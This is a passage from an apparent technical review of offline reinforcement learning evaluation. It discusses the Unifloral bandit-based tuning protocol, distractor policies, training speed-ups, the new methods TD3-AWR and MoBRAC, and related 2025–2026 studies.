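| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,148 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 | 12 |
| MOPO | 11 | 18 | 30 | 46 | 78 | 30 |

CQL wins easily on the final score, but cloning's final score of 2,179 is still higher than CQL's expected score with four policies. BREMEN scores lower than CRR with four policies and higher with eight. With a single policy, cloning leads CQL by only 21 units of reward, less than one normalised point, so the two are practically tied.

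Some reversals reflect the size of the search more than the algorithm. BCQ leads PLAS through 13 configurations, but no more were tried for BCQ, and PLAS passes it from the fourteenth on. MOPO overtakes BREMEN and CRR only because Qin and colleagues tried twice as many configurations of it. To remove this difference, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov ran cloning, CQL and TD3+BC themselves with equal search sizes on industrial control, stock trading and building energy tasks. Cloning again did well at small budgets, probably because it has few settings to get wrong, so a random configuration comes close to its best. This makes cloning a safe choice for someone who can test only a few configurations, but it doesn't mean that cloning can learn the best policy.

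The measure sets its budget in policies rather than episodes. In the NeoRL data, each policy's score is an average over 1,000 episodes, so a budget of four policies amounts to 4,000 episodes in the environment. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov concede that a measure based on the best policy is poorly suited to risky applications, because it ignores the harm that worse candidates may do during testing.

### Four versions of the problem

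Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers often solve different problems but call them all offline reinforcement learning. They distinguish four variants by when researchers may use the real environment.

| Variant | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Train one policy without touching the environment | Leave it unchanged |
| Pre-deployment selection | Train several policies, test them for a limited number of episodes, keep the best | Leave it unchanged |
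| Post-deployment selection | Train several policies without touching the environment | Switch between them according to the returns they earn |
| Offline-to-online | Train one policy, with limited interaction | Continue training it on new data |

According to the Unifloral paper, many papers use pre-deployment selection without saying so, because they report a final score after tuning in the simulator. They rarely state how many episodes the tuning took, and they treat each policy's average return as if it could be measured exactly.

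A user can also combine variants. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one interaction budget for both testing candidate policies and fine-tuning them, and switches to another candidate when fine-tuning stops helping. Raising the budget from 160,000 to 320,000 interactions changed the scores only modestly.

To make tuning budgets comparable, Jackson and colleagues count a method's hyperparameter ranges as part of the method and require the same ranges on every dataset. In CORL, SAC-N uses 10 critics on HalfCheetah and up to 500 on Hopper, which this definition treats as different methods. SAC-N must instead search the whole range from 5 to 200 critics on each dataset, and the episodes used in that search count toward its tuning budget.

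### The protocol step by step

The protocol measures pre-deployment selection, with the budget counted in test episodes.

1. Researchers draw 20 configurations at random from the method's ranges and train one policy with each, using a different seed every time.
2. They run each finished policy for a large number of episodes and record every return. After that they no longer need the policies, because the remaining steps only simulate tuning with the recorded returns.
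3. They draw eight of the 20 policies, which represent the candidates that one user might have trained.
4. A bandit algorithm decides which of the eight to test next. Each test, or pull, produces the return of a single episode.
5. After every pull, the researchers take the policy with the highest estimated return so far and look up its true average. That is the score the user would get by stopping there.
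6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 500 times and plot the average score against the number of pulls, with a 95 percent confidence interval.

The bandit has to divide its pulls between policies that look good and policies it has hardly tested. Jackson and colleagues use an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which in its classic form pulls the policy with the highest value of

$$\bar r_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

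Here $\bar r_i$ is policy $i$'s average return so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $n_i$ is the number of times the bandit has pulled it, and $n$ is the total number of pulls. Suppose one policy has averaged 0.60 over 20 episodes and another has averaged 0.55 over two. Their values are 1.16 and 2.31, so the bandit tests the second, less-tested policy next. A user who had to stop then would still deploy the first policy because its average is higher.

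The left end of the resulting curve is the average score of policies from the method's hyperparameter ranges. The right end is the expected score of the best of eight policies, which is close to what Kurenkov and Kolesnikov would report for a budget of eight. Most papers report only a score like the one at the right end.

The limit of eight candidates affects the right end of the curve. If one of the 20 policies scores 90 and the other 19 score 50, the best policy is among the eight only 40 percent of the time, so the curve levels off at 66 however many episodes the user runs. Jackson and colleagues fix the number at eight but encourage others to try different values.

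The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because all 500 repetitions reuse the same 20 policies. If scores vary across configurations with a standard deviation of 30, the average of 20 policies has a 95 percent margin of about 14 points, but the margin calculated from the 500 repetitions would be 2.6 points at the first pull. The code's README, *Unifloral*, shows an example with 1,000 repetitions and up to 200 pulls, but extra repetitions only shrink the interval further. Training another 20 policies would show how much the curve varies from one set of policies to another.

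### Results on nine datasets

Jackson and colleagues tested ten algorithms on three locomotion datasets (hopper-medium, halfcheetah-medium-expert and walker2d-medium-replay), three Adroit pen datasets (human, cloned and expert), kitchen-mixed, maze2d-large and antmaze-large-diverse. They took each algorithm's hyperparameter ranges from its original paper and combined the ranges when a paper gave several.

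No algorithm did well on every dataset. ReBRAC had the highest score at some number of pulls on five of the nine datasets, and IQL on four. These counts can overlap, because the best algorithm on a dataset can change with the number of pulls. Jackson and colleagues recommend both as the clearest baselines for new work.

The three model-based methods, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, did badly on the six datasets outside locomotion. They never ranked above sixth of ten, and none beat behavioural cloning at any budget. Their original papers had tested them only on locomotion, so their hyperparameter ranges suited those tasks. COMBO's result deserves less weight than the other two because its Hopper scores in this codebase suggest a fault. MOPO's result is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that a MOPO-style method remained far behind CQL on the pen task even after an automated search.

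### Distractor policies

Some of the curves fall before they rise, although more testing should lead to a better choice of policy. Jackson and colleagues traced the dips to what they call distractor policies. Among the ReBRAC policies they trained on hopper-medium, one cluster had a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum episode return. A user who sees only one episode per policy can easily pick a distractor that happened to score well in that episode.

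Suppose four of the eight candidates always score 80. The other four are distractors that score 95 in 30 percent of episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 56.5. After one pull, the user has tested one random policy, which has an expected score of 68. After eight pulls, one per policy, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one distractor has scored 95, so the expected score of the top-ranked policy drops to 62. Repeated tests correct the mistake, because a distractor has less than a 1 in 500 chance of averaging at least 80 over ten episodes.

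The dip gets deeper as the number of candidates grows, because each additional distractor is another chance of a lucky episode. Someone limited to 20 episodes may therefore do better choosing among four candidates than among 20. Expected online performance doesn't capture this effect, because it is calculated as if one test gave a policy's true average.

However, part of the dip comes from the selection rule. A user who knew that single episodes are unreliable could run each policy for several episodes before trusting a high score, or could favor policies whose training settings were similar to those of other policies that did well. The protocol lets researchers define their own tuning algorithm as part of a method, so a better selection rule could improve a method's curve without changing how it trains policies.

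### Small code differences and faster training

Most new algorithms modify an older one, so their code should differ from the older algorithm's code only where the algorithms differ. Jackson and colleagues found many unrelated differences in existing libraries, including single-file ones such as CORL. They rewrote the algorithms so that each file differs from the one it builds on by as few lines as possible. For example, their EDAC file differs from their SAC-N file mainly in the added term that makes the critics more diverse.

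They wrote the code in JAX and compiled the entire training loop, which made training much faster. The next table gives the minutes needed for a million training steps on halfcheetah-medium-expert with one GPU.

| Algorithm | Unifloral | CORL | OfflineRL-Kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1.7 | 15.0 | 19.8 |
| TD3+BC | 3.1 | 42.5 | 56.1 |
| IQL | 4.0 | 65.0 | 79.7 |
| ReBRAC | 6.8 | 8.7 | – |
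| SAC-N | 7.7 | 98.8 | 107.5 |
| CQL | 9.8 | 180.3 | 203.9 |
| MOPO | 14.0 | – | 168.1 |
| EDAC | 20.8 | 113.0 | 127.1 |
| COMBO | 22.0 | – | 289.6 |

These times give average speed-ups of about 14 over OfflineRL-Kit and 11 over CORL. The paper's introduction lists speed-ups of 131.5 and 74.8, evidently by mistake, since those are exactly the two libraries' average training times in minutes in this table. Much of the real gain comes from JAX itself, since JAX-CORL, an independent port of CORL, trains TD3+BC in 6.9 minutes and IQL in 5.2.

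The speed matters because the protocol needs 180 training runs per method, 20 on each of nine datasets. At the speeds in the table, running it for the eight algorithms that both libraries implement would take about 3,200 GPU-hours in OfflineRL-Kit and 250 in Unifloral.

Jackson and colleagues also combined the components of these algorithms, except CQL's, in one program called Unifloral, after which the codebase is named. Its settings cover the networks and optimiser, the critic's objective, the policy's objective and the learned model of the environment. The policy, for example, minimises

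$$\beta_Q \mathcal{L}_Q + \beta_{BC}\,\mathcal{L}_{BC} - \beta_H \mathcal{H}$$

$\mathcal{L}_Q$ is lower for actions with high estimated values, $\mathcal{L}_{BC}$ measures the distance from the recorded actions, and $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random the policy is. IQL sets $\beta_Q$ to zero and only clones the recorded actions, SAC-N sets $\beta_{BC}$ to zero, and TD3+BC uses both terms but no bonus for randomness. Each algorithm is then a list of settings, so a researcher can swap one component by editing a configuration file.

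### TD3-AWR and MoBRAC

To demonstrate this, Jackson and colleagues built two new methods without changing any code. TD3-AWR is ReBRAC with a different cloning term. ReBRAC pulls the policy equally towards every recorded action, while TD3-AWR borrows IQL's advantage weighting, which multiplies the pull by

$$\min\left(100,\; e^{\eta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}\right)$$

$V(s)$ estimates the state's value, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the weight favours better actions. An action that looks better than usual for its state gets a weight above 1, and a worse one gets a weight near 0.

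TD3-AWR scores higher than ReBRAC at every tuning budget on six of the nine datasets and lower at every budget on one. It scores higher than IQL at every budget on seven. TD3-AWR has more hyperparameters to search than ReBRAC, which would normally lower its scores at small budgets, yet it leads on halfcheetah-medium-expert and pen-expert even after few pulls. Since most other settings stayed the same, this is fairly good evidence that the weighting helps.

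MoBRAC keeps MOPO's learned model but trains the policy with ReBRAC instead of SAC-N. Jackson and colleagues report that it beats the older model-based methods on six datasets and ties with MOPO on three, although elsewhere in the paper they name maze2d-large as the only exception to its lead. The result suggests that weak policy training held MOPO back. It doesn't show that the learned model helps, because they plot MoBRAC only against other model-based methods and not against plain ReBRAC, which is MoBRAC without the model. If ReBRAC does equally well, a user can save the time it takes to train the model.

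Both tests also have a selection effect. Jackson and colleagues thought of TD3-AWR after seeing ReBRAC and IQL lead on these nine datasets, and of MoBRAC after seeing model-based methods fail on them, then tested both ideas on the same nine. The recorded returns and inherited ranges limit how much the team could favour its own methods, but a test on other D4RL datasets would be more convincing. At ReBRAC's speed, nine more datasets would take about 20 GPU-hours per method.

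### The range is a result of tuning too

The protocol counts the episodes used to choose hyperparameters within a range, but not those used to choose the range itself. Suppose half of a method's range produces policies that score 80 and the other half produces policies that score 20. Its curve starts at 50 and climbs towards 80 as the bandit rejects the bad policies. If researchers had privately found the good half beforehand and published only that range, the curve would start at 80, and the same algorithm would seem to need no tuning.

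The ranges in the experiment differ a great deal in width.

| Method | Settings that vary | Range |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Weight on the value term | 1 to 4 |
| IQL | Expectile (how far value estimates lean towards better outcomes) | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| IQL | Advantage-weighting strength | 0.5 to 10 |
| ReBRAC | Policy penalty | 0.0005 to 1 |
| ReBRAC | Critic penalty | 0 to 0.1 |
| EDAC | Number of critics | 10 to 50 |
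| EDAC | Diversity weight | 0 to 1,000 |

The protocol penalises wide hyperparameter ranges partly by design, because a method that works only in a small part of its range needs more episodes to tune. But a range's width also reflects how ambitious the original study was. TD3+BC's range is narrow because Fujimoto and Gu searched little, whereas ReBRAC's had to cover dozens of datasets.

How researchers sample from a range also matters. Drawing ReBRAC's policy penalty uniformly between 0.0005 and 1 puts 90 percent of the values above 0.1, while drawing it uniformly on a logarithmic scale puts only 30 percent there. On datasets that need a weak penalty, the two methods could produce quite different curves from the same published range.

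A fixed range also rules out sensible adjustments that need no testing. For example, ReBRAC uses a higher discount factor of 0.999 on AntMaze, where a user knows in advance that the reward comes only at the goal. Jackson and colleagues list 0.99 as ReBRAC's only value. If they also used it on antmaze-large-diverse, as their definition implies, they probably lowered ReBRAC's score there, because its performance on AntMaze depends heavily on the higher factor. A better definition would allow rules such as "use 0.999 if rewards are sparse", provided researchers fix the rule before testing and base it only on information available without the environment.

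*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends tuning and comparing algorithms on separate environments. For this protocol, that would mean choosing the hyperparameter ranges on some tasks and drawing the curves on others. Most of the ranges came from papers that had tuned on D4RL, so they already reflect some tuning that the protocol doesn't count.

### How far nine datasets can stand for many

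*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) provides a way to check the choice of nine datasets. Omi, Bae and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets from Minari, D4RL's successor, using nearly a million GPU-hours. They typically tried 200 configurations of an algorithm on each dataset and tested every final policy for 100 episodes.

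When random subsets of the 57 continuous-control datasets were compared with the full set, the winner differed for 24.7 percent of subsets with ten datasets and 15.5 percent of those with 20. A random set of nine would therefore give the wrong winner about a quarter of the time. The nine D4RL datasets were chosen to cover five domains, so they may represent the field better than nine random ones, but they are still too few to separate methods with close averages. Their only Adroit task is pen, which appears in three versions.

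The choice of algorithms limits the conclusion as much as the choice of datasets. Jackson and colleagues did not test ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions. ACT performed best overall on continuous control in the study by Omi and colleagues. In that study, IQL was among the leaders on data from trained agents, but both IQL and ReBRAC did much worse on human demonstrations.

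The larger study supports the protocol on another point. Scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92 percent of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83 percent after Omi and colleagues removed outliers. Twenty runs therefore reveal more about a method when each uses a different configuration than when they cover four configurations with five seeds each. Seeds mattered about as much as configurations only among the best quarter of configurations.

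In the same study, most of the gain in the best score on continuous control came within the first 25 to 50 configurations, but the ranking of algorithms was still changing after that. Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 configurations as a practical compromise. At 100 episodes each, that is 2,500 to 5,000 episodes per dataset, compared with 200 in the README's example. A ranking based on that many episodes is informative for researchers with a simulator, but the left part of a Unifloral curve is more relevant to someone with a real machine.

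### Tuning without test episodes

One response to the protocol is to reduce the tuning budget to zero. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), two of whom also co-wrote the Unifloral paper, propose a method for this called TOReL in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*. TOReL learns an ensemble of environment models from the dataset, runs each candidate policy in those models, and keeps the configuration with the highest predicted return. The predicted returns can be inaccurate as long as they rank the candidates correctly.

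Fellows and colleagues compared TOReL with the bandit on ReBRAC policies. To match TOReL, the bandit needed 16,000 additional online samples on HalfCheetah, 36,000 on Hopper, 7,700 on the pen task and 5,000 on the hammer task. It did not match TOReL on Walker2d within the budget they tested. If a sample is one environment step, 16,000 samples are 16 full HalfCheetah episodes, which is little in a simulator but could be a lot on a machine that a bad policy might damage.

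TOReL's predictions had a strong and statistically significant correlation with true returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. A user cannot directly tell whether a new task resembles those 18 or the other ten. For the comparison on D4RL, Fellows and colleagues also took their candidate configurations from Jackson and colleagues, so the ranges still reflect earlier tuning in the simulator.

Another option is to stop tuning for individual datasets. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) uses one configuration per domain and calls dataset-specific tuning overly optimistic for users who cannot test online. For IQL-style critics, it sets the expectile to 0.7 on locomotion and Kitchen and to 0.9 on AntMaze. This approach is simple, but the settings follow earlier methods, and the episodes used to find those settings remain uncounted.

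### Uptake in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS accepted the Unifloral paper as an oral presentation in 2025. AIMS CDT, an Oxford doctoral programme, reported in *Congratulations to Matt Jackson, Uljad Berdica and Jarek Liesen* that this put the paper in the top 0.35 percent of submissions. Other researchers have since used both the code and the protocol. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates tasks for testing automated algorithm discovery, bases its offline reinforcement learning task partly on the new ReBRAC code.

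*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the protocol to its method, LAVL, and a baseline, HIQL, on six OGBench datasets. Each method gets 24 trained policies, and the bandit again works with eight at a time over 500 repetitions. LAVL leads at every budget on all six datasets. But each pull gives the bandit a policy's average return over 250 episodes instead of the return from one episode. The bandit can therefore identify the best of its eight candidates after eight pulls, or 2,000 episodes, even when they include distractor policies. The curves are closer to expected online performance than to the original protocol, and their horizontal axis understates how many episodes tuning would require.

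*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method, BGP, has a success rate on a maze with teleporters of 65 percent after one evaluation episode, 80 percent after 35 and 84 percent after 200. The best baseline, tuned for that task, reaches 53 percent. BGP's lead after one episode means that an average configuration from its range beats a tuned baseline, which is a stronger claim than a high best score. The strength of that claim depends on how wide the range is and how the researchers arrived at it.

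Some recent work still tests on a narrow range of datasets. *Beyond Static Datasets* (2026) introduces MoReBRAC, which adds a learned model to ReBRAC much as MoBRAC does. It compares MoReBRAC with plain ReBRAC, a comparison that is missing for MoBRAC. However, it uses only D4RL's locomotion datasets, and the model-based methods in the Unifloral experiment failed on all the other datasets.
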